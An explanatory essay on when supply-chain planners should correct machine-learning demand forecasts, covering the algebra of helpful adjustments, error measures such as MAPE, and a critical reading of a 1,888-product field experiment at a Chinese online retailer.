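# When experts should correct AI demand forecasts

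## What a planner can know that a model cannot, and when a correction helps

Demand forecasting means estimating how much of a product customers will buy over a coming period. Retailers and manufacturers make a separate forecast for each stock-keeping unit (SKU), a single product as the company counts it, so a large and a small bottle of the same shampoo each get their own. Buyers use forecasts to decide how much to purchase, factories to schedule production, and warehouses to decide how much stock to hold and where. Forecasting too little demand leads to empty shelves, while forecasting too much leads to markdowns or, for food, spoilage.

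In most supply-chain companies, a computer produces a model forecast of demand, which a person called the planner reviews and may change. The decision to change it is an intervention, and the adjustment is the size and direction of the change. Machine learning has improved model forecasts, leaving companies unsure how much human review they still need. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) argues that once a model has a long sales history to draw on, the planner only needs to monitor demand and intervene when something irregular happens. Whether this is right depends on what a planner can know that the model cannot use, and on how good an adjustment must be to do more good than harm.

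### From sales records to a reviewed forecast

Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, studied a European maker of household and personal care products. Each month, a software package produced a statistical forecast, one month ahead, for each of about 400 SKUs, and company experts routinely revised these forecasts. Between March 2004 and July 2007, they changed 4,779 of 6,882 forecasts (69%), and 71% of the changes were upward.

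Newer systems use more than past sales. Revilla and colleagues studied one whose inputs included the retailer's own demand signals, scheduled promotions and shipment records. It forecast 13 weeks ahead. Planners' work has also become more formal. In *Phorecaster 365* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026), a design for pharmaceutical sales forecasting, the software queues forecasts by criteria such as sales volume, recent bias or a coming product change. The planner accepts, adjusts, defers or escalates each one, and must give a reason for any adjustment. The system keeps the original model forecast beside the new one. Without the original, a company cannot find out whether its planners helped.

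A forecast is also separate from the decision based on it. How much to order depends on delivery times, stock in hand, expiry dates and capacity, as well as expected demand. A planner worried about running out should hold more safety stock rather than raise the forecast. In practice, people mix the two up. *Judgmental adjustments*, a chapter in the OTexts forecasting textbook, gives the example of an Australian tourism committee whose published forecasts stayed too optimistic for years, and asks whether its members had confused forecasts with targets.

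### What "well-calibrated" means here

A forecasting model has parameters, which are numbers that set how strongly it responds to each input. They determine, for example, how much weight last week's sales get relative to last year's, how far a 20% discount lifts sales, and how high the December peak is. Fitting the model means choosing the values that would have produced the smallest errors on past sales. One odd week can change the parameters a lot if the model has two months of history, but hardly changes them if it has three years. Revilla and colleagues write of a model "calibrated using large historical data sets", and a well-calibrated model here means one whose parameters come from a long and relevant sales history. Relevance matters as much as length, because even ten years of sales in shops are a poor guide to sales through an app.

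Statisticians use "calibrated" in a different sense, to mean that a model's stated probabilities are accurate. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that next month's demand will be between 80 and 140 units. If the model is well calibrated, demand will fall inside about nine in ten such ranges over many forecasts. Kazemzadeh and Naderi, who use the word in this sense, want this rate checked at the horizon that matters, because errors in one-day-ahead forecasts cannot show how wide a 30-day-ahead range should be.

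Accurate single-number forecasts don't guarantee ranges of the right width, or vice versa. A model fitted on five years of data can give excellent single-number forecasts with ranges that are far too narrow, and a crude model that always forecasts the yearly average can give ranges of exactly the right width. The argument for monitoring relies on the ranges being the right width.

### Three ways for a good model to go wrong

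A structural break is a lasting change in how demand behaves. For example, a discount grocer might open next door to a supermarket and permanently take a fifth of its weekly sales. The supermarket's model, fitted on years of higher sales, will keep forecasting too much until it has enough weeks of data at the new level. A long history is a handicap here because the old weeks outnumber the new ones. *Demand Forecasting in the Presence of Systematic Events* (2019) states more generally that statistical methods lose accuracy when past data give no basis for estimating the effect of a discontinuity.

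A new variable is an influence on demand that the model has no input for. Suppose a cosmetics retailer starts selling lipstick through live video streams. Sales now move with the number of viewers, but the model uses only price, season and promotions. Viewer counts exist, but the model does not yet use them. The planner can adjust the forecast for them until the company has a few months of counts and adds them to the model. The planner should then stop, because adjusting for something the model already includes is double counting.

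Outside knowledge is information relevant to demand that the planner has and the model does not. For example, a supermarket chain's buyer tells a cereal maker that the chain will drop one of its products in March. The sales figures don't yet reflect this, so no model that works from them could predict the fall. Some outside knowledge is about the data themselves. Kazemzadeh and Naderi point out that recorded sales fall below demand whenever stock runs out, and a planner who remembers that the shelves were empty in June can tell that June's low figure does not mean low demand.

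The categories overlap, since a planner may hear about a structural break before it happens. The distinction is still useful because the categories call for corrections of different lengths. One large order justifies adjusting the forecast for one month, while a lasting change justifies adjusting it every month until somebody refits the model.

Such knowledge does not always make forecasts more accurate, and a jump in demand is much easier to explain afterwards than to forecast. Kerkkänen and Huiskonen (2014), in *The role of contextual information in demand forecasting*, studied a large process-industry company whose salespeople forecast each customer's orders using contracts, preliminary orders and customers' inquiries. When the researchers showed managers odd jumps in past demand, the managers could often explain them. For example, a customer had switched to a cheaper product, or another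 sales unit had taken over the account. Yet the salespeople's forecasts were not consistently better than forecasts from demand history. They were more accurate for some individual customers, but the two methods were about equally accurate when the company added customers together.

### The broken leg, and the case for using both

The American psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas in the 1950s, gave the standard example of outside knowledge that should override a formula. Suppose a formula with a good record predicts from a man's habits whether he will go to the cinema this week, and an observer then learns that he has just broken his leg. The observer should drop the formula's prediction, because the man won't go. People break their legs so seldom that no sample of cinema visits would have contained enough cases to estimate the effect.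 Forecasters call such a fact a broken-leg cue. A fair retail equivalent is a safety recall of a pushchair, which stops sales whatever the season or the price.

Most of the outside information a planner gets is weak, such as a salesperson's feeling about the spring or word that a customer "might" take more. People also see irregularities in series that contain none, so letting planners override a formula makes some forecasts worse, even when some of the exceptions they spot are real. Kerkkänen and Huiskonen conclude from earlier studies that outside knowledge helps most when it is highly reliable and concerns a dramatic change. They add that nobody had defined how reliable the knowledge, or how dramatic the change, needs to be.

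In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990), Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch made the best-known case for keeping the manager in the forecasting process. They argued that a model applies the same weights every time, unaffected by fatigue or optimism, while a manager is inconsistent but flexible and can notice a cue missing from the database. To isolate the manager's contribution, they separated out the part of each manager's forecast that the model's variables could not account for, which they called intuition. This part contains both useful knowledge and noise. Across five business forecasting situations, a combination of model and manager always beat either alone. It raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, by an average of 0.09 over the better of the two, a gain of 16%. They also assessed a simple rule that gives the model's and manager's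 forecasts equal weight.

The result has a simple statistical explanation. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) notes that the managers and the models in the study were about equally accurate. When two unbiased forecasts are equally good and their errors differ, the errors partly cancel in the average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging removes a quarter of the mean squared error. So complementary strengths, in this sense, require only that the manager and the model be wrong on different occasions.

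In 1990, Blattberg and Hoch worked with what they called simple database models. Each promotion calendar or customer signal that a company has since added to its model is information that a manager once contributed and no longer can. Their finding supports combining the model's forecast with the manager's, but it doesn't show that an equal split is still right for a company with a much richer model.

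### How good an adjustment has to be

A little algebra turns "reliable enough" into a number. Let *s* be the model's error, actual demand minus the model forecast, and let *a* be the planner's adjustment. After the adjustment the error is *s* − *a*. The change in squared error is

(*s* − *a*)² − *s*² = *a*² − 2*as*.

Squared error falls on average when the average of this expression is negative. Writing E for the average over many items, that means

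E(*as*) > ½ E(*a*²).

The left side measures how much the adjustments and the model's errors move together. The right side is a penalty for the size of the adjustments, which applies whether or not they are right.

Suppose planners add 100 units to each forecast for a set of products, so that E(*a*²) is 10,000 and the hurdle is 5,000. If demand exceeds the model forecast by 60 units on average, E(*as*) is 100 × 60 = 6,000, which is above the hurdle, and squared error falls by 2,000 per item. If demand exceeds the model forecast by only 40 units on average, E(*as*) is 4,000, and squared error rises by 2,000 per item. The planners adjusted in the right direction in both cases, but in the second they made the forecasts worse because they added more than twice the average shortfall, and so overshot by more than the model had fallen short.

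The planners' information was good in that case too, and they simply used too much of it. If the company multiplies every adjustment by some number *k*, the change in average squared error becomes *k*²E(*a*²) − 2*k*E(*as*), which is lowest at

*k* = E(*as*) / E(*a*²).

For the products with an average excess of 40 this gives 4,000 / 10,000 = 0.4. Cut from 100 units to 40, the adjustment lowers squared error by 1,600 per item where the full adjustment had raised it by 2,000. The products with an average excess of 60 gain as well: at 60 units the saving is 3,600 rather than 2,000. To calculate *k* a company needs a record of past adjustments and of the demand that followed, and the forecasting scholar Nigel Harvey recommends keeping one in Foresight's *When and How Should Statistical Forecasts be Judgmentally Adjusted?*

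Blattberg and Hoch's rule of averaging the model's forecast with the manager's is the special case where *k* is one half, because the average lies halfway between the two. Halving the adjustment improves accuracy whenever E(*as*) is more than a quarter of E(*a*²), which is half the threshold for the full adjustment. This makes averaging a forgiving rule for a company without the records to calculate a better *k*.

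The same condition shows how noise can make an informed adjustment harmful. Suppose a planner knows something real, worth 50 units up or down, but misjudges its size by a random amount that is typically 60 units. The knowledge contributes 50² = 2,500 to E(*as*), but the threshold is half of 2,500 + 3,600, or 3,050, so the adjustment makes the forecast worse on average. If the typical misjudgement were 40 units, the threshold would be 2,050 and the adjustment would help. In general, an adjustment that combines real information with unrelated noise helps only if the information is larger than the noise, with both measured as average squares. Swings in demand that neither the planner nor the model could foresee don't affect this comparison, because they add the same amount to the squared error before and after the adjustment.

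When an analyst fits a linear model by least squares, the remaining errors have no linear relation to the inputs, because otherwise different parameters would have made them smaller. More flexible models come close to this when the history is long and still applies. A planner who adjusts because of an input that such a model already uses therefore has an E(*as*) near zero, and the adjustment raises expected squared error by about its own average square. If a discount usually adds 100 units, the model includes it, and the planner adds another 100 for the same discount, squared error rises by 10,000 per item. The textbook rule in OTexts is equivalent. It says that planners should adjust only when they have important information that the model lacks, and never to fix a pattern that the model seems to have missed.

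A well-calibrated model therefore leaves planners fewer reasons to intervene, but it doesn't remove them all. As the history grows, the part of E(*as*) that came from poorly estimated discount or seasonal effects disappears, while the part that came from the buyer's telephone call remains.

### The same tip under a different yardstick

All of this assumes that the company scores forecasts by squared error, which penalizes one large miss more than several small ones adding up to the same total. Many companies instead use absolute error, the number of units by which a forecast missed, which can change whether a correction helps.

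Suppose there is a 40% chance that a customer will buy 100 units more than usual. Demand then exceeds the model forecast by 40 units on average, as it did above. Raising the forecast by 40 units cuts the expected squared error from 4,000 to 2,400, but it raises the expected absolute error from 40 units to 48. Kerkkänen and Huiskonen work through the general case. Under absolute error, a possible increase from a single customer justifies an adjustment of any size only if it is more likely than not, so true and relevant information about a less likely increase cannot improve a company's score on that measure.

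The condition is easier to meet when customers are forecast together. With two customers of the same size, each of whom may independently buy more, the threshold for adjusting their combined forecast drops from 50% to about 30%. A planner can therefore have good enough information to adjust a region's forecast even when it is too weak to adjust the forecast for a single shop.

Whether a correction for a single event helps also depends on how well the planner knows its timing. Suppose a customer is certain to place one extra order of 100 units in the next four months, with each month equally likely. Without a correction, the monthly forecast has an expected absolute error of 25 units from this order. A planner who adds 100 units to every month to be safe triples that error to 75, and smaller additions increase it proportionally. Even with only two possible months, equally likely, an adjustment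 does not reduce the expected error.

A lasting rise of 100 units with an uncertain starting date is different. Suppose the rise is equally likely to begin in any of the next ten months, and the planner has to set all ten forecasts in advance. The best course is to leave the first five forecasts alone and add 100 units to each one from the sixth month on, when the rise is more likely than not to have begun. This reduces the total expected absolute error over the ten months by 300 units. A planner can therefore improve the forecast by correcting for a structural break even when its date is vague. News of a one-off order may still be useful to the warehouse, but it does little for the forecast until somebody can say which month the order will land in.

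### Measuring whether planners helped

Companies check their planners with forecast value added, the accuracy gained or lost between the model forecast and the adjusted forecast. In the worked example, the adjustments reduced squared error by 2,000 per item for one set of products and increased it by 2,000 for the other. *FVA A Reality Check*, an article in the practitioners' journal Foresight, applies the measure to every step of the forecasting process, arranged as a staircase. The bottom step is a naive forecast, such as a repeat of last month's sales. Suppose the naive forecast has an average error of 40%, the model 30%, and the final forecast 33%. The model reduced the error by 10 percentage points, and the planners then increased it by 3. A manager who compared only the naive and final forecasts would see a 7-point improvement and miss that the planners had made the model's forecast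 worse.

For a fair comparison, Kazemzadeh and Naderi require both forecasts to cover the same products, dates, horizons and outcomes. They also warn against using the result to rank planners, since managers tend to give the difficult products to particular people, whose low scores may reflect those products rather than their skill.

Stockouts can also make a good correction look like a mistake, because companies usually score forecasts against recorded sales. If a planner correctly raises a forecast from 100 units to 150 but the warehouse has only 100 to ship, recorded sales come to 100. The model's forecast then looks perfect, and the planner's looks 50 units too high.

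The choice of error measure can also reverse the conclusion drawn from the same forecasts. The most popular measure in practice is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which divides the size of each miss by actual demand and averages the results. Davydenko and Fildes show why it is poorly suited to evaluating adjustments. When a product with a forecast of 50 sells 5, the error is 900%, and a few such cases can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. When the product sells nothing, the percentage is undefined and the analyst has to drop the case.

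MAPE also favours low forecasts. Davydenko and Fildes borrow an example in which demand is equally likely to take any value between 10 and 50. A forecast of 30 misses by 10 units on average, the least possible, and a forecast of 22 misses by 11.6. But MAPE is about 44% for the forecast of 30 and about 38% for the forecast of 22, so a company that rewards a low MAPE would reward the forecast with the larger average error.

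Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) makes upward adjustments look worse than they are and downward ones look better. Suppose the model forecasts 100 units and the planner raises the forecast to 150. If 150 units sell, the planner has removed a miss of 50 units, and the percentage error drops by 33 points. If 50 units sell, the planner has added 50 units to the miss, and the percentage error rises by 100 points. Both changes are 50 units, but the rise in percentage error is three times as large as the drop. The imbalance reverses when the planner cuts the forecast from 100 to 50.

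The measure that Davydenko and Fildes recommend avoids dividing by demand. For each SKU *i*, the analyst divides the mean absolute error of the adjusted forecasts by that of the model forecasts. Call this ratio *r*ᵢ, and let *n*ᵢ be the number of forecasts behind it. The average relative mean absolute error is then

AvgRelMAE = exp( Σ *n*ᵢ ln *r*ᵢ / Σ *n*ᵢ ),

a weighted geometric mean of the ratios. A value of 0.90 means that adjustments cut the typical error by 10%. The geometric mean is there for fairness. If planners halve the error on one product and double it on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their ordinary average is 1.25, which looks like a loss, while their geometric mean is 1.

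For the adjusted forecasts of the European manufacturer, the measures gave these results:

| Measure | Upward adjustments | Downward adjustments | All adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE, most extreme 2% trimmed | 31.0% → 40.6% | 48.7% → 30.1% | 34.5% → 37.2% |
| Median absolute percentage error | 25.5% → 20.7% | 23.9% → 17.3% | 25.0% → 20.0% |
| AvgRelMAE (model forecast = 1) | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

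The planners' adjustments made the forecasts less accurate overall as measured by trimmed MAPE, but much more accurate as measured by the median percentage error, which doesn't reflect how large the worse half of the errors are. AvgRelMAE shows a 10% improvement, most of it from downward adjustments, which cut the error by 29%, compared with 4% for upward ones. Of all the adjustments, 57% brought the forecast closer to actual demand. Among upward adjustments, 53.5% did, which is not much better than chance.

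A report that planners "improved accuracy" or "made it worse" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used, and some of the disagreement between older studies comes only from their use of different measures. AvgRelMAE assumes that a miss of 100 units counts exactly ten times as much as a miss of 10. Where a single large miss can stop a production line, Davydenko and Fildes allow the analyst to use mean squared error in the same ratio, and the comparison then tests the condition E(*as*) > ½ E(*a*²).

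## An experiment with 1,888 products at a Chinese online retailer

The view that a planner should mainly monitor a well-fitted model comes from a short passage in the article by Revilla and colleagues, where the expert's role "reduces to monitoring the evolution of the demand pattern" and intervening on irregularities. The passage supports one of four hypotheses that the researchers tested in a field experiment. They worked with a multinational consumer goods supplier that had annual revenue above $70 billion and sold to one of the largest online retailers in China. For 50 weeks, a machine learning system forecast the retailer's weekly demand for 1,888 SKUs, and the researchers varied how many steps of the forecasting process planners could change.

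### Uncertainty, horizon and four hypotheses

The researchers expected the value of human intervention to depend on the forecast horizon and on uncertainty, which in practice meant a shortage of sales history. People are poor at separating signal from noise in a short series because they give too much weight to the latest figures and see trends where there are none. A model also has little history to use, but it can draw on sales of related products and outside data on a scale no person can manage. For a product that has sold for years, the model can estimate trend and seasonality on its own, and the planner can then add outside knowledge, such as a competitor's move or a change in the range on sale.

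The argument about the horizon is that planners forecasting two weeks ahead tend to react to the newest sales figures, which they have just seen. They often make small changes to the model's forecast, and earlier research found that such changes frequently lower accuracy. When people forecast further ahead, they rely less on the last few weeks and more on the long-run average, and they can use what they know about how sales of similar products grow and then decline.

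From this reasoning the researchers derived four hypotheses:

- H1: when uncertainty is high, more human intervention makes forecasts less accurate.
- H2: when uncertainty is low, more human intervention makes forecasts more accurate.
- H3: at short horizons, full automation gives the most accurate forecasts.
- H4: at long horizons, the highest level of intervention gives the most accurate forecasts when uncertainty is low and the least accurate when it is high.

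H2 and H3 conflict for an established product two weeks ahead, where H2 implies that the most intervention is best and H3 implies that none is. H2 is also hard to reconcile with the passage on monitoring that leads up to it. A planner who only watches for irregularities will leave most forecasts alone, yet H2 implies that accuracy rises with the level of intervention. H2 and the passage are consistent only if more intervention means more chances to catch an irregularity, rather than more changes to forecasts.

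A separate difficulty with H1 is that planners may know something will happen without knowing how large its effect will be. This applies even to product launches, though the article lists plans for introducing new products among the information planners have and models lack. MIT CTL's *Pair People and AI for Better Product Demand Forecasting* (2024), a notice of later work by Saenz and a colleague, gives the example of the shoe company Aldo. Aldo knew about the Barbie tie-in because it was an official marketing partner, but its Barbie platform shoes still sold out within 24 hours.

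### How the system produced a forecast

Ma's *Human-Machine Teaming for Intelligent Demand Planning* (2020), a master's thesis by one of the article's four researchers, describes the system in more detail. It almost certainly reports the same experiment, since two of its groups have the same sizes as two of the article's.

Before the project, the supplier forecast demand for the whole country and gave the retailer an average share of it. The new system also used the retailer's own forecast, which arrived every week. It worked in six steps:

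1. It translated the retailer's product codes into the supplier's.
2. It estimated the retailer's share of national demand for each SKU at each distribution centre.
3. It multiplied the supplier's national forecast by that share.
4. It weighted the result against the retailer's own forecast.
5. It laid out the combined forecast for the next 13 weeks.
6. It released the forecast to production and distribution planning after a final review.

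Suppose the supplier expects to sell 10,000 bottles of a shampoo nationally and the system estimates the retailer's share at 12%. The supplier's forecast for this retailer is then 1,200 bottles. If the retailer forecasts 1,500, and the system weights the retailer's forecast at 0.6 and the supplier's at 0.4, the combined forecast is 1,380.

The system set the shares and weights with a neural network and ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average), a standard statistical method that predicts a series from its past values and past errors. The network was a multilayer perceptron, a simple design that passes information in one direction through layers of connected units.

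Planners had the most to do in steps 2 and 4. In step 2, they could raise the retailer's share in a region where it was running a promotion. In step 4, Ma reports, they could give more weight to the retailer's forecast when the supplier had plenty of stock, and to the supplier's forecast when stock was short. The step 4 changes reflect what the supplier can deliver rather than what the retailer wants, so some of the experiment's interventions were supply decisions entered as forecasts. An accuracy score doesn't measure whether those decisions were good.

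### Three groups of products

The researchers assigned each SKU at random to one of three groups and kept it there for all 50 weeks. In the automation group (873 SKUs), planners could change nothing. They could intervene in steps 2 and 4 in the adjustable automation group (746 SKUs) and in all six steps in the augmentation group (269 SKUs). The researchers capped the size of the augmentation group because full intervention took so much work.

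Fifteen planners took part. Each had more than four years' experience in online retail and was responsible for particular product categories. They could look up company data and ask colleagues about changes in areas such as marketing or production. They knew that the company recorded their interventions so that it could improve the system, but not that they were in an experiment with different conditions.

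To measure uncertainty, the researchers used a product's age. They counted a product as new if it had launched less than six months before the forecast, which made 27% of the products new and the rest established. Although the system ran for 50 weeks, the analysis uses only the results for week 50, which ended in April 2020. The reported errors were:

| Products and horizon | Automation | Intervention in two steps | Intervention in all six steps |
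|---|---|---|---|
| Established, 13 weeks | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |
| Established, 2 weeks | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| New, 13 weeks | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
| New, 2 weeks | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |

These averages are adjusted for differences in price, turnover, category and the retailer's own classification of its products. Each one estimates what the average error would have been if every product of that age had been in that group. The method uses one model to predict a product's group and another to predict its error, and it gives sound estimates in large samples if either model is right. It cannot adjust for differences that the researchers did not measure.

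The article also reports treatment effects, which are proportions of the comparison group's average error rather than absolute differences. An effect of −0.51 for full intervention on established products at 13 weeks means that the error was 51% lower than the automation group's, at 0.78 instead of 1.59. The effect of 1.47 for new products at two weeks means an increase of 147%, from 0.81 to 1.99. The computer code in Ma's thesis confirms this interpretation, since it divides each difference by the comparison group's average.

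Revilla and colleagues conclude that the results fully support H1 and H4, support H2 and partly support H3. The table supports H1 and H2 less strongly than they conclude. For new products, only intervention in all six steps did harm. Intervention in two steps made no statistically significant difference at either horizon, so the evidence is only against heavy involvement in new products. For established products two weeks ahead, H2 and H3 conflict, and neither was right. Intervention in two steps cut the error by 39%, while intervention in all six did no better than automation.

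*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites a large field experiment in retail forecasting as showing that automation performs best when uncertainty is high and the horizon is short. But in the matching case in this experiment, new products at a two-week horizon, automation clearly beat only the heaviest form of intervention. Studies at car-parts retailers suggest that intervention works better than automation for new products.

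### The experiment did not test monitoring

The experiment's groups differed in where planners could intervene, but no group had a rule for when to intervene, which is what defines the monitoring role. Planners in the augmentation group could have changed every forecast every week or only the few that looked wrong. The article does not report how many forecasts they changed, by how much or for what reason, so the results don't show whether a few well-founded corrections would have a different effect from constant adjustment.

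If planners in the augmentation group worked on every step of every forecast, as the article's description suggests, the 13-week result for established products counts against the monitoring role, because the group with the most involvement had by far the lowest figure. The two-week result gives more support to limiting planners' involvement, but the planners in the better group were limited to two steps, not to irregularities. Ma says promotions and stock levels came in at those same two steps. Step 1 was about product codes, and planners rarely had reason to intervene in step 3 unless a very large promotion overloaded a warehouse, so access to those steps gave them few new facts to use.

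A direct test would keep an automated group and add two groups in which planners had access to the same steps. In one, planners could make any change they liked, and in the other they would have to name an irregularity before changing anything. The company would log each reason and each original forecast, which would let it calculate whether the changes met the condition E(*as*) > ½ E(*a*²).

### A 13-week score that may not measure error

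The table uses a different measure for each horizon. The two-week score is MAPE, so 0.50 means 50%. The 13-week score is what the supplier called layout accuracy. Ma explains that it equals 100% when forecast and demand match, more when the forecast is too high and less when it is too low. That describes the ratio of forecast to demand, yet both the thesis and the article treat lower scores as better, which would give a forecast of zero the best possible score.

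If the 13-week figures are such ratios, then for established products, automated forecasts were on average 59% too high, forecasts with two-step intervention 35% too high, and forecasts with full intervention 22% too low. The groups would still rank in the same order, but the "51% cut in error" would not be a cut in error. For new products, automated forecasts would be 5% too high, forecasts with two-step intervention 8% too low, and forecasts with full intervention 123% too high, so automation would rank first rather than second.

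Even on this reading, the average ratio is a poor measure of accuracy for individual products, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If one product is forecast at half its demand and another at one and a half times its demand, their average ratio is 1. The average of 1.05 for the automated forecasts of new products could therefore come from accurate forecasts or from large errors in both directions.

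The figures for full intervention on new products are consistent with each other. A forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100% of demand, so an average MAPE of 199% at two weeks is possible only if some forecasts were several times actual demand, apparently because planners with access to every step expected too much of some launches. A few products may have been enough to raise the average this far. If new products made up the same share of this group as of the whole sample, there were about 73 of them. Ten with errors of 900% and 63 with errors of 90% would give an average of about 200%.

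It is also unclear whether "13 weeks" and "2 weeks" are horizons. Revilla and colleagues describe them as how far ahead the forecasts were made. In Ma's account, they are the number of recent weeks included in the score, so a two-week score could include forecasts made at any distance. On either account, the difference between 1.59 and 0.50 doesn't show that errors tripled with distance. The results bear on H3 and H4 only if Revilla and colleagues' description is correct.

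### One week in the spring of 2020

Using only week 50 discards most of what a 50-week experiment could have shown. Data from earlier weeks would show whether the differences between groups were stable and whether planners improved with practice. A single week also provides less independent evidence than 1,888 products suggests, because a promotion or delivery problem that week could affect hundreds of products together, and 15 people made all the interventions. In Ma's thesis, each of the 873 and 746 entries is a record of one SKU at one distribution centre, so the same product may appear more than once.

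The week also fell early in the pandemic, which was itself a structural break. China's first lockdowns began in late January 2020. A forecast made 13 weeks before April dates from around then or earlier, and a score covering the latest 13 weeks spans the same change. This may explain why the automated 13-week figure is worse for established products (1.59) than for new ones (1.05), when a long history should have made established products easier to forecast. If the lockdowns made that history misleading, planners had a real irregularity to correct, and their lower figures would support the monitoring role. The published results don't show whether planners corrected for the pandemic or simply preferred lower forecasts.

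Revilla and colleagues write that people who relied on experience often forecast badly when the pandemic struck, and that human thinking may be too slow to absorb such unusual information. They propose starting with automated forecasts built on information about the anomaly, with planners then adjusting the system quickly as they learn how the virus affects demand. This is in tension with the article's monitoring passage, which assigns irregularities to the planner, because a pandemic is one of the largest irregularities demand forecasting has faced.

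### The cap, and a missing comparison

The cap on the augmentation group leaves fewer products for estimating the effect of full intervention. The article does not explain how the researchers chose which SKUs to keep under the cap. If they chose at random, the cap only made the estimate less precise, but if they chose by workload or importance, it also undid part of the random assignment.

The cap also affects what a company could expect from copying the arrangement. The 269 SKUs averaged about 18 for each of the 15 planners, who also handled products in the two-step group. Full intervention for all 1,888 would mean about 126 each. A planner with 18 products can call the sales department about most of them, and it is far from certain that the gain for established products would last if each planner had seven times as many.

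Ma's thesis includes a group that the article leaves out, with 1,281 records handled in the old manual way. The manual group's average MAPE was 1.65, compared with 0.66 for automation. The difference shows the value of the new system as a whole, but it isn't a fair comparison between people and a model, because planners in the manual group did not use the retailer's forecast.

The thesis also reports results for new and established products together, and these are much weaker than the article's. Average MAPE was 0.66 with automation, 0.60 with two-step intervention and 0.82 with full intervention, and neither form of intervention differed significantly from automation. The three groups had almost the same 13-week score. This is compatible with the article, since gains for established products and losses for new ones could cancel out, but the article's main finding depends on splitting the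 products by age. The thesis splits them by turnover instead, and reports that two-step intervention cut MAPE by 44% for slow sellers but made no significant difference for fast ones. It does not state the article's four hypotheses, so the pattern by age is better treated as a finding that needs replication than as a confirmed prediction.

The effect on stock levels was clearer. Compared with automation, two-step intervention reduced stock by 25%, while full intervention increased it by 33%. Ma recommends two-step intervention largely for this reason. Since planners could take stock into account in step 4, the reduction may have come from better supply decisions rather than better forecasts.

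### Newer models

The experiment compared people with a model from 2019 and 2020, so the gains in the established rows may not carry over to newer systems.

Online retailers now run much larger forecasting models. *TimeHF* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 6 billion parameters at the Chinese retailer JD.com. The company's analysts had built specialised models for particular kinds of product, and the large model was trained to favour forecasts like those from these models, so some of the experts' judgement went into it before it made any forecast. JD.com used it to replenish more than 20,000 products automatically.

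Its successor, tested in *TimeHF 2.0* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026), reads promotion plans and business experience written in ordinary language. Planners used to add this knowledge after the model had made its forecast. If a planner writes that a campaign has moved, the model adjusts the forecast based on what it has learned from past sales. On 200,000 SKUs between January and September 2026, the system raised the accuracy of daily national forecasts by 18.25% relative to the company's original deep learning model. If the original model was 60% accurate, for example, the new one would be about 71% accurate.

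The written knowledge added little on average. In daily forecasts for distribution centres, accuracy rose by 19.44% with it and 18.02% without it. The few products that had news worth writing down may still have benefited a lot. New products remained the hardest to forecast. Over the periods JD.com uses for planning, accuracy rose by 9.28% for new products nationally, about half the 19.52% for bestsellers.

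How much a planner can improve a new product's forecast depends heavily on the model. Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, compared several kinds of model on public retail data. They kept some existing items out of training, then used each model to forecast those items from their recent sales. In the worst case, LightGBM, a widely used method that combines many small decision trees, forecast only two thirds of actual sales. A "world model", which keeps a running description of each item and updates it under the planned prices and promotions, stayed within 11%. Raising the LightGBM forecasts could improve them a lot, but the same correction could easily make the world model's forecasts worse. The world model was also clearly more accurate on six of nine data sets for items with less than 26 weeks of history, almost the same cut-off as in the Chinese experiment.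 Iyer and Dabbeeru did not test launches with no sales at all.

However, age alone doesn't make the experiment's model weak. In simulations, *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compared automatically configured ARIMA with large models pretrained on many other series. Several of the newer models did not clearly beat it. One of them, Chronos-2, won ten of the significant comparisons and lost ten. These models were given only the past values of each series, without promotion plans or a retailer's own forecast. ARIMA is still competitive under those conditions, and the larger change since 2020 may be in how much of the planner's information a company can give the model.

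## What company records show about planners' corrections

The Chinese experiment produced one usable week of results from one supplier. Ordinary company records cover far more corrections, in several industries and over several years.

### Size and direction

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and their outcomes from four supply-chain companies for *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. Planners revised the software's forecasts, officially to allow for exceptional circumstances. At one company they revised 91% of the forecasts, so most of the circumstances must have been fairly ordinary.

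On average, planners' adjustments made forecasts more accurate at three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones. Planners also moved the forecast in the wrong direction more often when they raised it, meaning that demand turned out to be lower than the model's original forecast.

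Small adjustments probably do damage because of why people make them. A large change takes some confidence, and a planner who makes one usually has a particular event in mind, whereas a small change may just be a reaction to last month's sales. Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin (2016), in *Do ‘big losses’ in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts’ behaviour?*, list four reasons for changing a statistical forecast. Only one, a coming event such as a promotion, a strike or a competitor's launch, involves outside knowledge. The others are to bring the forecast into line with a budget or target, to feel that the forecast is theirs when they distrust the software, and to account for a pattern they think they see in noise.

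Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, later analysed the public data from six studies, about 147,000 forecasts, in a single framework. The original results had been hard to compare because the studies asked different questions and used different methods. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias (the tendency to miss in one direction) for only just over half of SKUs. Upward adjustments were again more likely to do harm, while downward ones usually helped, particularly when large.

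Results differed a great deal between companies. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, quote a 2023 version of the analysis in which the figure for improved accuracy ranged from 16.5% in one data set to 84.4% in another. These are most likely the shares of SKUs whose forecasts improved. If so, planners improved the forecasts for about one product in six in the first data set and five in six in the second, and a company can't learn much about its own planners from the average.

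The six data sets also gave only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. They seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or were poor guides to future demand. In *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, a talk about the same data, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) say that a large error in the previous forecast or a bias towards optimism can prompt an adjustment. The planners may well have had some outside knowledge, but they changed so many forecasts for other reasons that its benefit is hard to find in the results.

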